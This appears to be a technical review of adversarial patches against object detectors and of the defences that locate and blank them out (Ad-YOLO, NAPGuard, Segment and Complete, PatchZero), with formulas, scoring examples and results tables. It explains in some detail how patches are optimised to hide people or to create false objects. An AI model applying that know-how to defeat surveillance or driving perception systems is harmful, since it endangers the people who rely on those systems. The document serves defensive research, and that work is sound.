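# Finding and removing adversarial patches before object detection: methods, adaptive attacks and the comparison with adversarial training

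## Object detectors, adversarial patches and how defences are scored

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Detectors are used in autonomous driving, robotics and video surveillance. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to cause detection errors. The attacker can print the patch and hold it, wear it or stick it on a wall, so the attack requires no access to the camera or the computer running the detector. One family of defences adds a front-end, a component that locates the patch and usually removes it so that the detector can work on the rest of the image.

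### What a detector outputs

YOLOv2, a fast and widely used detector, reduces an image to a grid 32 times coarser, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell predicts five boxes, which gives 845 candidates per picture. Each prediction contains the position of the box's centre, its width and height, an object confidence (the probability that the box holds any object, also known as objectness) and a score for every class. The detector multiplies object confidence by class score, drops low-scoring boxes and discards those that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector because a single pass through one network produces both boxes and classes. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a first network proposes regions that might hold an object, and a second assigns each region a class and adjusts its box.

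### The attack as an optimisation problem

Building a patch resembles training a network with the roles reversed. The trainer holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower its error; the attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise it. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\hat P(x,l)=\arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(h(A(x,l,P));\,y\big)$$

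Here x is the clean image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and y is the list of true boxes and labels. The detector is h, and L is its loss, which grows with its errors. The function A(x, l, P) puts patch P on image x at location l. The budget ε limits how much the attacker can change any one pixel. At ε = 1 there is no limit, which suits a printed patch.

The function A produces the attacked image x⊙(1−m) + P⊙m, where the mask m is 1 on the patch's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) use this form in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* to distinguish patches from older adversarial examples, which alter every pixel by an amount too small to see. A patch alters few pixels but can change them by any amount, so defences that assume the attacked image is close to the original do not carry over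 to patches.

Attackers usually solve the problem with projected gradient descent. They compute how the loss changes with each patch pixel, move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clip the result to the allowed range and repeat. Liu and colleagues take 200 steps of 0.01. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) noticed that an early attack, *DPatch* (2018), did not clip, so its patches contained pixel values that no real image can have.

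The formula above yields an image-specific patch, made for one picture and one position. That is the stronger attack, and Liu and colleagues test with it for that reason. But a person carrying a printout cannot know the exact frame the camera will take, and needs a universal patch, one that works across scenes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the idea for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. They optimised the patch's average effect over many images, locations l and transformations t, such as rotation and scaling. For a detector the same idea reads

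$$\hat P=\arg\max_{P}\ \mathbb E_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\mathcal L\big(h(A(x,l,t(P)));\,y\big)\Big]$$

Brown and colleagues put an adversarial sticker on a table next to a banana, and the classifier's prediction changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

With a detector, the attacker also chooses what kind of error to cause. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, which can be just as dangerous. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a patch on the road for another car and brakes or swerves to avoid it. The attacker selects the type of error through the choice of loss. Raising the detector's total loss, as in the formulas above, may cause both kinds of error.

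### A patch that hides people

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced a patch designed to hide a person from a detector, which later work calls AdvPatch. It is a square about 40 cm across that the person holds in front of their body. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothes, build and pose and have no fixed spot for a patch.

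The procedure starts by running YOLOv2 over ordinary photographs to find the people in them. The program then pastes the current patch at a fixed position within each person's box, after turning it by up to 20 degrees, rescaling it, adding noise and shifting its brightness and contrast. It feeds the result back to the detector and changes the patch's pixels to lower the sum

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

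The first term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The last term is the highest object confidence anywhere in the image, and minimising it hides the object from the detector. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial.

Average precision (explained below) is set to 100 for the unpatched photographs. It fell to 94.02 with a patch of random noise and to 25.53 with the optimised patch. Lowering only the "person" class score was far less effective, reducing average precision to 82.08, while lowering the product of class score and object confidence reduced it to 42.8. Patches that targeted the class score tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one came to resemble a teddy bear.

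The printed patch also worked on video, but mainly when the person held it in the right place, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Some later work tried to make the attack less dependent on placement. *PBCAT* (2025) describes adversarial textures, which are patterns that repeat across a whole outfit so that the attack works from many viewing angles.

### Why a small patch disturbs distant predictions

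Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster but otherwise work normally. This seemed right at first, as *DPatch* reports that patches made for classifiers failed against Faster R-CNN, which classifies roughly 20,000 regions per image. However, patches optimised against the detector itself succeeded.

Saha and colleagues placed a 100 by 100 pixel patch, which covered under 6% of the image, in the top-left corner and used only photographs in which it touched no object of the class under attack. YOLOv2's mean score over all classes fell from 76.04 to 55.42, and its scores for trains and aeroplanes fell by almost 35 points. White squares and random noise in the same corner did not lower the scores. They also removed any false boxes at the patch, so the whole drop came from the detector missing real objects elsewhere.

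Each layer of the network mixes values from neighbouring positions, so the part of the image that can influence a given neuron, its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. In the last layers of a deep detector, it covers the whole image. This usually helps, because an object's surroundings are evidence about what it is, but it also lets the patch's extreme values affect the calculation for an object on the far side of the image. Saha and colleagues tried shrinking the filters in the late layers, but accuracy on clean images became poor. Liu and colleagues conclude that taking the patch out of the input removes both its local and its distant influence, which is the reasoning behind most front-ends.

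A patch's influence weakens with distance. Lee and Kolter optimised one universal patch to suppress every object in view, and it cut YOLOv3's score from 55.4 to 13.8 when placed at random positions. In a live webcam test, their printed patch had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it failed to suppress those detected with the highest confidence.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the detector's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker, who has neither weights nor gradients, can query the detector and learn from its scores, or build the patch on a different model and hope that it transfers. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses queries, adjusting the patch's position, texture and size within a fixed number of them. Braunegg and colleagues found that transfer varied between detectors. Patches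 made for Faster R-CNN and pasted into images digitally produced the intended false object 50% of the time on that detector, 37% on RetinaNet and 4% on SSD.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters separately from their knowledge of the detector. A non-adaptive attack is optimised against the detector alone, even if the attacker knows every weight of the detector. An adaptive attack is optimised against the detector and the defence together, with full knowledge of both, which also requires usable gradients through the defence. Most of a defence's apparent benefit can disappear under an adaptive attack. Liu and colleagues put JPEG compression, a crude way of cleaning an image, in front of a detector that scored 14.4 under attack when undefended. With compression, the detector scored 37.2 against non-adaptive patches but 18.0 against adaptive ones.

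Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs and regenerating those inputs as the model changes. The model is normally the detector, but in some front-ends it is the patch-finding network.

### Scoring a detector under attack

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The Pascal VOC challenge requires an IoU above 0.5, as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 25 pixels sideways, they share 15,000 pixels and cover 25,000, so IoU is 0.6 and the prediction counts. With a 50-pixel shift, IoU drops to 0.33 and the prediction fails, although half of each box still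 lies inside the other.

Average precision at this threshold (AP50) summarises the detector's performance on one class. Suppose the test photographs contain four people, A to D, and the detector returns five "person" boxes. The scorer ranks the boxes by confidence and goes down the list. At each row, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the four people found so far.

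| Confidence | Best match | IoU | Verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | 0.82 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | B | 0.71 | correct | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.75 | A | 0.64 | false (A already found) | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | C | 0.55 | correct | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | D | 0.30 | false (overlap too small) | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP50 is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before measuring the area, the scorer removes dips in the curve by giving each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes this step in detail. Precision is then 1 for recall up to 0.5, 0.75 for recall between 0.5 and 0.75, and 0 for higher recall, because the detector never finds D. The AP50 is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or 68.75%.

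Now suppose A holds up a hiding patch that removes both boxes on A. Only B and C remain as correct detections, and AP50 falls to 50%. If instead nobody hides but an appearing patch adds one false "person" with a confidence of 0.97 at the top of the list, AP50 falls to 48.3%, even though the detector still finds everyone it found before. Because we can't tell from a drop in average precision alone which harm occurred, Saha and colleagues removed the false boxes at the patch before computing average precision.

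Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes. Neither figure is easy to compare between papers. In Lee and Kolter's tests, the same unattacked YOLOv3 scored 55.4 when they kept almost every box and 40.9 when they kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on clean photographs as the ground truth, which explains their perfect starting score. The choice of detector matters even more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, average person AP50 under hiding attacks with no defence ranged from 4.56 to 65.14 across 11 detectors. Interpreting a defended score therefore requires the undefended and clean scores of the same detector.

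Some papers score a front-end by how accurately it locates the patch. Zheng and colleagues found this a poor guide to protection, since the defence that located patches best did not protect the detector best.

Attack success rate is measured per attack instead of per box, and it depends on how success is defined. For appearing attacks, Braunegg and colleagues require a box that overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and has a confidence above 0.30. A targeted attack succeeds only if the box also has the class the attacker intended. On photographs of printed patches, Faster R-CNN reported the intended class 11% of the time and a false object of any class 38% of the time.

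Five test sets recur in this work:

- COCO: Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, labelled 2.5 million objects of 91 types in 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes.
- Pascal VOC: the yearly challenge, which ended in 2012, covers 20 classes, among them people, cars, dogs and sofas.
- INRIA Person: these photographs show mostly full-length pedestrians, which makes it easy to place a patch consistently.
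- xView: *xView* (2018) offers overhead imagery with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes.
- APRICOT: 20 volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, all of them appearing attacks.

### Three answers

A front-end finds the patch and usually blanks it out before the detector runs. A certified defence systematically masks parts of the image and comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, such as a maximum patch size, can succeed. Adversarial training leaves the patch in the image and trains the detector to detect objects correctly despite it.

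## Teaching the detector to recognise patches as a class

The simplest front-end adds a patch class to the detector and trains it to report a patch and the person wearing it together. A detector trained on Pascal VOC can already report overlapping objects, such as a dog and the sofa it is lying on. The defence needs no second network and adds almost no running time. It leaves the pixels unchanged, so a false patch detection cannot erase a real object from the image. The patch box also shows an operator that someone is attacking the system, and where the patch is. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, built this defence into YOLOv2 and called it Ad-YOLO.

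### One more number per box

For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs 5 + n numbers, of which n are class scores. Ad-YOLO adds a score for the patch class, which makes 5 + n + 1. With a 13 by 13 grid, five boxes per cell and the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, the size of the output changes from

$$13\times13\times5\times(5+20)=21{,}125\quad\text{to}\quad 13\times13\times5\times(5+20+1)=21{,}970$$

The difference is 845 numbers, one per candidate box, or 4% of the output. The running time hardly changes because all the earlier layers keep their structure.

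Ji and colleagues train the network on new data, so its weights change. They combine ordinary photographs from Pascal VOC and INRIA Person with INRIA photographs in which a program has pasted patches onto the people. The labels for a patched photograph keep the person's box and add a box for the patch. The loss is YOLOv2's usual loss plus a term for the patch score. Training therefore penalises the network for missing either the patch or the person behind it.

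### Two hundred patches from four detectors

A detector needs varied examples to learn a new class. Ji and colleagues generated theirs with the attack of Thys and colleagues, which lowers object confidence. They first attacked M0, a YOLOv2 trained on Pascal VOC. They pasted the resulting patches onto INRIA photographs and retrained the detector to get M1, then repeated the cycle twice to get M2 and M3.

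They ran five attacks on each of the four models, each from a different starting pattern, and saved ten snapshots of the patch during each attack. This produced 200 patches, which they named Inria-Patch. They used 160 to train Ad-YOLO and kept 40 for testing. The retraining rounds add variety because patches vary greatly between models but look fairly similar when optimised against the same one.

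### Results on people and patches

Ji and colleagues report small losses on clean images and a large gain under attack:

| Test | YOLOv2 | Ad-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, clean, mAP over 20 classes | 73.05 | 72.35 |
| INRIA, clean, person AP | 88.13 | 86.91 |
| INRIA with the 40 test patches, patch AP | no patch class | 83.91 |
| INRIA, white-box attack on the detector in question, person AP | 33.93 | 80.31 |

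Ad-YOLO's person AP was 79.70 on training photographs with training patches and 77.82 when both the photographs and the patches were new, so it did not simply memorise its training set. But the 40 test patches came from the same attack method and the same four models as the other 160, so we can infer little from the small gap about other kinds of patches.

Ad-YOLO also detected both the wearer and the patch in two real scenes where printed patches were worn on the chest. In one crowded test photograph, it missed a patch that overlapped other people but still detected the people, which suggests that detecting a person doesn't depend on detecting the patch.

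### What the white-box attack aimed at

The attacker in the last row of the table had Ad-YOLO's weights and computed gradients through the whole network. But the loss had the same three terms as Thys and colleagues', and Ji and colleagues state no term for the patch class, so the attack did not aim at that class. They report only person AP after the attack.

This omission matters less for the person score than for the patch alarm. Ad-YOLO does not erase patches from the image, so an attacker who only wants to hide a person does not need to hide the patch too. But the patch AP of 83.91 comes from patches optimised against other detectors, and Ji and colleagues did not measure how often Ad-YOLO detects patches designed to avoid being detected.

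The 80.31 figure may also not be the worst case for detecting the person. The attack lowers object confidence, and Ad-YOLO counts a patch as an object. If Ji and colleagues minimised the highest object confidence in the image, as Thys and colleagues did, the optimiser may have used many of its steps to suppress the box around the patch instead of the box around the person. A different attack could make the detector classify the person as a patch, an error that is possible only because the defence added that class.

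The patch optimised against Ad-YOLO itself appears to have been a weak attack. Person AP was 80.31 under that patch but 77.82 under the 40 test patches, which were optimised against other models. Unless the patches differed in size or placement, an attacker with full knowledge of Ad-YOLO could have done better by reusing the test patches.

### How much of this is adversarial training?

Since Ad-YOLO leaves the patch in the image, its ability to detect people with patches must come from training on images of them. This resembles adversarial training with an added patch label. The main difference is that Ji and colleagues fixed the 160 patches in advance, whereas adversarial training keeps regenerating the attack as the model changes. Using a fixed set is faster, because the attacks can run in parallel and the detector then needs only one ordinary training run.

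Ji and colleagues compared Ad-YOLO with M1, M2 and M3, detectors they had retrained without a patch class. Under white-box attack, these reached a person AP of 58.62, 56.38 and 61.65, against 80.31 for Ad-YOLO. The gap can't be credited to the patch class alone, because M1 had trained only on patches optimised against M0, while Ad-YOLO had trained on patches from all four models. The comparison lacks a control, a YOLOv2 trained on the same 160 patches without the patch label.

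Training on more varied patches can make a detector more robust even when it has no patch class. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, put YOLOv10 through five rounds of attack and retraining. When they trained each new detector on only the three newest patches, it handled the previous round's patches worse than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set removed this problem. Patch variety may also explain some of Ad-YOLO's advantage over M1 to M3.

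Bayer and colleagues also warn against patching too many of the people in the training images, because the detector may learn to treat the patch as part of a person and then report people who are not there. They patched each person with a probability of 25%. A separate patch label should help a network distinguish patches from people, but Zheng and colleagues found that Ad-YOLO, which has such a label, still classified the patches of an appearing attack as people.

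### Ad_YOLO+ and moving targets

In *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) adapted the idea for robots that follow a target. Their Ad_YOLO+ adds a patch detection layer to the end of YOLOv5x, a large and more recent YOLO model. They first trained the network on COCO without the new layer, then trained the full model on batches of 80% clean and 20% patched images. The patched images are drone photographs from the VisDrone-2019 dataset, with each patch scaled to cover 30% of the target's box so that the network learns from patches of many sizes and positions.

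In a driving and flight simulator, the attacker's patch covered part of the car that the robot was following. Ad_YOLO+ detected the target with an AP50 of 71.44, compared with 8.76 for an undefended YOLOv5s. Part of that gap may be due to network size, since YOLOv5s is much smaller than YOLOv5x. Ad_YOLO+ improved on the original Ad-YOLO by only 2.28 points under attack and 2.61 points on clean images. It processed 18 frames per second, about as fast as YOLOv5x alone.

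Two of Gu and colleagues' claims are weaker than their wording suggests. Their attack is non-adaptive by the usual definition, because they optimised the patches against ordinary YOLOv5 models. They call it adaptive because the patch follows the target and changes size from frame to frame. The robust accuracy of up to 85.34% that they call "provable" is best read as a measured score, since they give no proof that covers all patches within a stated limit. In their own tests, accuracy also dropped on patches generated from COCO or ImageNet photographs instead of VisDrone, and Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect some of these patches at all.

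### NAPGuard, a detector for patches alone

Adding a patch class to an object detector means one network has to detect both objects and patches, which may make it worse at finding patches. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a separate YOLOv5 whose only class is "patch". It focuses mainly on naturalistic patches, which attackers make with image generators to look like a dog, a flower or a cartoon character.

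Their method assumes that a patch's adversarial effect lies mostly in its high frequencies, meaning fine detail and sharp edges. In a naturalistic patch, this detail resembles that of the surroundings, so a detector that has learned to look for a conspicuous texture will miss it. Wu and colleagues deal with this in training by sharpening the entire image:

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x,\qquad L_p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|F(x_i)-F(G(x_i))\big\|^2$$

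The Laplacian ∇² measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and subtracting it strengthens fine detail everywhere. This makes the patch and its surroundings more alike. F(x) is the set of internal features that the network computes from image x. The alignment loss L_p is small when the network computes nearly the same features for the original and the sharpened image, so the network has to rely on cues that survive when the patch no longer stands out. Training minimises

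$$(1-\alpha)L_d+\alpha L_a+\beta L_p$$

where L_d is the ordinary detection loss on the original image, L_a is the same loss on the sharpened image, and the weights are α = 0.4 and β = 10.

A second step, feature suppression, applies when the trained network is in use. A filter keeps only the image's low frequencies, its broad shapes and shading. The program then slightly blurs the original image at the pixels where the filtered image exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations. This is meant to weaken natural content while leaving adversarial detail intact.

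To train and test the detector, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called GAP, which has 9,266 images containing 25 patches from eight attack methods. Fifteen of the patches are naturalistic, and only seven of the 25 appear in the training set. They also rebuilt Ad-YOLO on YOLOv5 and trained it on the same patches. The table shows how well each version located patches. The first two columns of scores are plain averages over attack methods, and the last pools all test images.

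| Patch AP50 | Other patches | Naturalistic patches | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO, rebuilt | 53.14 | 30.76 | 54.88 |
| Single-class YOLOv5 | 71.75 | 52.90 | 76.84 |
| … with suppression only | 72.32 | 54.05 | 77.19 |
| … with sharpened-image training only | 89.22 | 90.91 | 91.89 |
| … with both (NAPGuard) | 90.26 | 91.00 | 92.24 |

The first two rows support using a separate patch detector. With the same architecture and patches, the single-class network found patches much better than the one that also had to recognise 80 kinds of object. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra categories. But this comparison doesn't measure how well Ad-YOLO finds people, which is also part of its task. Zheng and colleagues measured person AP after blanking out the patch boxes each method predicted, and it was higher with NAPGuard than with Ad-YOLO.

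Nearly all of NAPGuard's gain comes from training on sharpened images with the losses L_a and L_p together. The supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024) reports an average AP50 on naturalistic patches of 74.18 with L_a alone, 79.74 with L_p alone and 90.91 with both. Suppression was meant for naturalistic patches but adds only 0.09 points on them. The frequency-based explanation is in doubt, because Zheng and colleagues found little difference between the high frequencies of naturalistic and other patches. Training on sharpened images could still work for another reason, such as making the network less sensitive to changes in image texture.

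The pooled score depends heavily on one kind of patch. More test images carry patches from T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, than from any other attack, and five of the six T-SEA patches were also in the training set. On AdvTshirt, a printed T-shirt patch that was not in the training set, NAPGuard's AP50 was 69.53.

NAPGuard also detected patches less reliably in high-resolution images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its patch AP50 was 99.46 on INRIA photographs but between 42.92 and 58.15 on four high-resolution datasets. It often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch entirely. Wu and colleagues had trained it on 416 by 416 pixel images with patches at only two relative scales, which may explain the drop.

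NAPGuard only locates patches, so protecting an object detector requires a further step. The supplement to *NAPGuard* tests a simple one, setting every pixel inside a detected box to zero before running an ordinary YOLOv5. Person AP50 rose from 1.20 to 78.86 against a T-SEA patch and from 35.11 to 73.29 against a naturalistic dog patch. It rose only from 74.59 to 84.29 against a naturalistic flower patch, because that patch had done far less damage.

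## Segmenting the patch and blanking it out before detection

NAPGuard marks a patch with a rectangle, and blanking out that rectangle also removes anything else inside it. A patch segmenter is more precise because it labels each pixel as patch or not patch. The defence blanks out the pixels labelled as patch and passes the rest of the image to an ordinary detector, whose weights are unchanged.

The main argument for this approach is that it leaves the detector unchanged. Many applications use pre-trained detectors that took a lot of time and computing power to train. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) argue in *Adversarial Pixel Masking* that adversarial training works poorly on such models because it trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. A segmenter doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images as long as it flags nothing in them. Training a small segmenter to withstand attacks also takes a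 fraction of the computation that the same training would take for the detector. But the approach works only if the segmenter finds patches that an attacker has tried to hide from it, and if the detector still works with part of the image blanked out.

### How SAC trains its segmenter

Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence by Liu and colleagues, segments patches with a small U-Net. This network shrinks the image to gather context, then enlarges it again, reusing fine detail from its earlier layers. It outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and SAC flags every pixel with a probability above 0.5.

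The training has two stages. For the first, Liu and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN detector to produce 55,000 images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained the segmenter on 50,000 of these, replacing each with its clean original 30% of the time, and kept the rest for validation. The segmenter learns by minimising the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L_{BCE}(\hat M,M)=-\sum_{i,j}\big[M_{ij}\log\hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\big]$$

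where M is the true mask, with 1 for patch pixels and 0 for the others, and M̂ holds the segmenter's probabilities. A patch pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if the segmenter gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

These images teach the segmenter what ordinary patches look like, but not what an attacker would do to evade it. The second stage, self adversarial training, therefore attacks the segmenter PS itself:

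$$\hat P(x,l)=\arg\max_{\|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big)$$

As before, A(x, l, P) puts patch P on image x at location l. The attack looks for the patch that makes the segmenter's mask as wrong as possible, and training then adjusts the segmenter's weights θ to correct the mask:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L_{BCE}(PS_\theta(x),\mathbf 0)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x,l}\big[\mathcal L_{BCE}(PS_\theta(A(x,l,\hat P(x,l))),\,M)\big]$$

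The first term penalises false alarms on clean images, whose true mask is all zeros. Liu and colleagues give it a weight λ of 0.3.

Neither formula contains the detector h or the list of true boxes y. The training program chooses where to put the patch, so it knows the true mask without human annotation and can use any collection of photographs. Leaving out the detector also makes each attack step much faster. One epoch of self adversarial training on COCO took about eight hours on ten GPUs with 200 attack steps per image, while an epoch of adversarial training for the detector took 32 hours with only 30 steps. SAC's first stage did use a detector and labelled boxes, however.

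To defeat the whole system, an attacker needs a patch that escapes the segmenter and still disrupts the detector. Self adversarial training covers only the first condition, so in principle it prepares the segmenter for a wider range of patches than an attacker can use. But the segmenter also learns to flag anything that looks like a patch, whether or not it would harm the detector.

### Completing the square

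A segmenter under attack may find only part of a patch, and the remaining pixels can still cause errors. If the defender knows that the patch is a square, they can use this to fill in the missing part. Liu and colleagues measure the segmenter's error by the Hamming distance d_H, the number of pixels on which two masks differ. With M̂ now standing for the flagged pixels, their shape completion comes with this guarantee:

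$$\text{if}\quad \frac{d_H(\hat M,M)}{s^2}\le\gamma,\quad\text{then the completed mask covers every pixel of } M$$

The side length of the patch in pixels is s, and γ is a threshold that the defender sets. The algorithm tries an s by s square at every position in the image. It keeps each square that differs from the segmenter's output on at most γs² pixels, and the completed mask is the union of the squares it keeps. If the segmenter mislabels at most γs² pixels, the true patch is one of those squares, so the mask covers it. A smaller mask could not give the same guarantee, since any of these squares might be the patch.

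Checking a square takes little work. Let T be the number of flagged pixels in the whole image and I the number inside the square. The masks differ on s² − I pixels inside the square and on T − I outside it, so

$$\frac{d_H}{s^2}=1+\frac{T-2I}{s^2}$$

Running totals over the image give I for each square in a few operations, and the time for the full search grows linearly with the number of pixels.

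For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, a threshold of 0.3 allows 3,000 wrong pixels. If the segmenter misses a quarter of the patch and flags nothing else, it gets 2,500 pixels wrong. T and I are then both 7,500, and the ratio for the true square is 0.25, which is below the threshold. The algorithm therefore keeps that square, and the completed mask covers the whole patch.

Suppose the segmenter finds the patch perfectly. A square shifted sideways by k pixels leaves out 100 × k flagged pixels and takes in 100 × k unflagged ones. Its ratio is 0.02 × k, so the algorithm keeps every shift of up to 15 pixels. The mask then extends up to 15 pixels beyond the patch on each side and, with its corners cut off, covers 16,420 pixels instead of 10,000. Meeting the guarantee therefore means blanking out part of the surrounding image even when the segmenter makes no mistakes.

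In practice, the defender does not know the patch size or how large the segmenter's error will be. On COCO, SAC tries squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels, starting with a threshold of 0.1. If no square passes, it raises the threshold to 0.37, then 0.56, and so on up to 0.99, stopping at the first value that produces a mask. With a perfect segmenter, this reduces the margin from 15 pixels to 5.

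The search also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an attacker gets the segmenter to flag only a 75 by 75 corner of a 100 by 100 patch. A 75-pixel square matches that output exactly, so the search stops at 0.1 and leaves strips about 22 pixels wide uncovered along two sides of the patch. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have covered the whole patch. With the search, full coverage is guaranteed only if the patch has one of the listed sizes and the number of wrong pixels is at most 10% of the patch's area.

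Because the formula counts wrong pixels anywhere in the image, a square can pass only if it contains more than half of all flagged pixels. With two patches of equal size far apart, no square passes, even if the segmenter finds both perfectly. Liu and colleagues used one patch per image. For patches of unknown shape, they blank out the completed mask and everything the segmenter flagged, which would also blank out both patches in the two-patch case.

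SAC is not a certified defence, because nothing limits how badly an attacker can mislead the segmenter. Shape completion can also mask so much of the image that detection becomes harder, as *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) shows in simulated driving scenes.

### SAC's results on digital patches

Liu and colleagues placed 100×100-pixel patches at random positions in 1,000 test images from each dataset. To attack the segmenter and the detector together, they had to approximate the gradients through SAC's thresholds. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

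| Setting | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, with or without SAC | 49.0 | 27.2 |
| Attack on the undefended detector | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC, non-adaptive attack | 45.0 | 23.2 |
| Adaptive attack, segmenter after the first stage only | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| … after self adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| … with shape completion as well (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, SAC lost only one point when the attack became adaptive, far less than JPEG compression did. Almost all of this resistance comes from self adversarial training, which attacks the segmenter during training. Without it, SAC was barely better than no defence. On the overhead images of xView, shape completion added more than self adversarial training did, which suggests that attackers there could often damage the mask without erasing it.

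Liu and colleagues then tested SAC against circles, rectangles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses with the same number of pixels as the squares, though SAC had trained only on squares and still completed its masks with squares. They report strong robustness for all five shapes, but the caption of their graph names only the rectangle, circle and ellipse. They also limited how much the attacker could change each pixel. SAC gave less protection as the patches became fainter, but it still scored well above the undefended detector. Faint patches are awkward for any defence that blanks out patches, because they leave part of the scene visible and the defence removes that too.

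When the patch was optimised in two other ways, with DPatch and with a momentum-based method, mAP with SAC stayed above 40 on COCO and above 21 on xView. The same segmenter also protected a different detector, SSD, without retraining. On clean images, SSD's mAP was 44.5 without SAC and 44.4 with it. Under the momentum attack, SAC raised it from 10.4 to 38.5. This is good evidence that one segmenter can protect several detectors, at least against patches made by gradient attacks with no constraint on appearance.

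Patches made for other purposes can look quite different. *Increasing Neural-Based Pedestrian Detectors' Robustness to Adversarial Patch Attacks Using Anomaly Localization* (2025) found that the self-trained version of SAC gave no useful protection against real-world patches for hiding pedestrians, and retrained SAC on such patches before making the comparison.

### Printed patches and APRICOT-Mask

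A printed patch changes shape and colour with the viewing angle and the light, and the training program no longer has an exact record of which pixels it covers. The APRICOT photographs came with only a box around each patch, so Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline the patches in all of them and released the outlines as APRICOT-Mask.

Segment and Complete (SAC) trained a larger U-Net on photographs of 54 APRICOT patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. Targeted attack success fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. This is encouraging, but a handful of photographs would change the result considerably. The attack was also weak to begin with, because the patches had been made to fool other detectors. APRICOT's makers printed them before SAC existed, so nobody had tried to hide them from the segmenter.

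### PatchZero trains on attacks against the whole system

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger segmenter, PSPNet, which combines information from regions of several sizes before labelling each pixel. Training starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. PatchZero has no shape completion and assumes nothing about the patch's size or shape. Instead, it enlarges the predicted mask by a few pixels (dilation), because the segmenter sometimes misses pixels at the border.

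The two defences also fill the hole differently. SAC sets the masked pixels to zero, which is black. PatchZero uses the average colour x̄ of the dataset:

$$x'=x\odot(1-m)+\bar x\odot m$$

Detectors normally subtract the average colour from the input before the first layer, so a region filled with that colour enters the network as zeros. This explains the name PatchZero.

Training again has two stages, but here both use the detector. Xu and colleagues first train the segmenter on an equal mix of clean images and images with non-adaptive patches of random size and position. When it begins to find these patches reliably, they switch to adaptive patches, which they optimise against the segmenter and detector together and regenerate at every training step. They wait until then because an untrained segmenter produces almost random gradients, which would mislead the attack. The adaptive patches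 change appearance during training, so the segmenter has to keep adjusting to them. Xu and colleagues found that it eventually detected them effectively.

This prepares the segmenter for the attack it will face, but unlike SAC's self adversarial training, it involves the detector and its labelled boxes in each training step.

Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on Pascal VOC with a Faster R-CNN detector and patches of 120 by 120 pixels. Their main measure, AP, averages over several IoU thresholds and is stricter than AP50.

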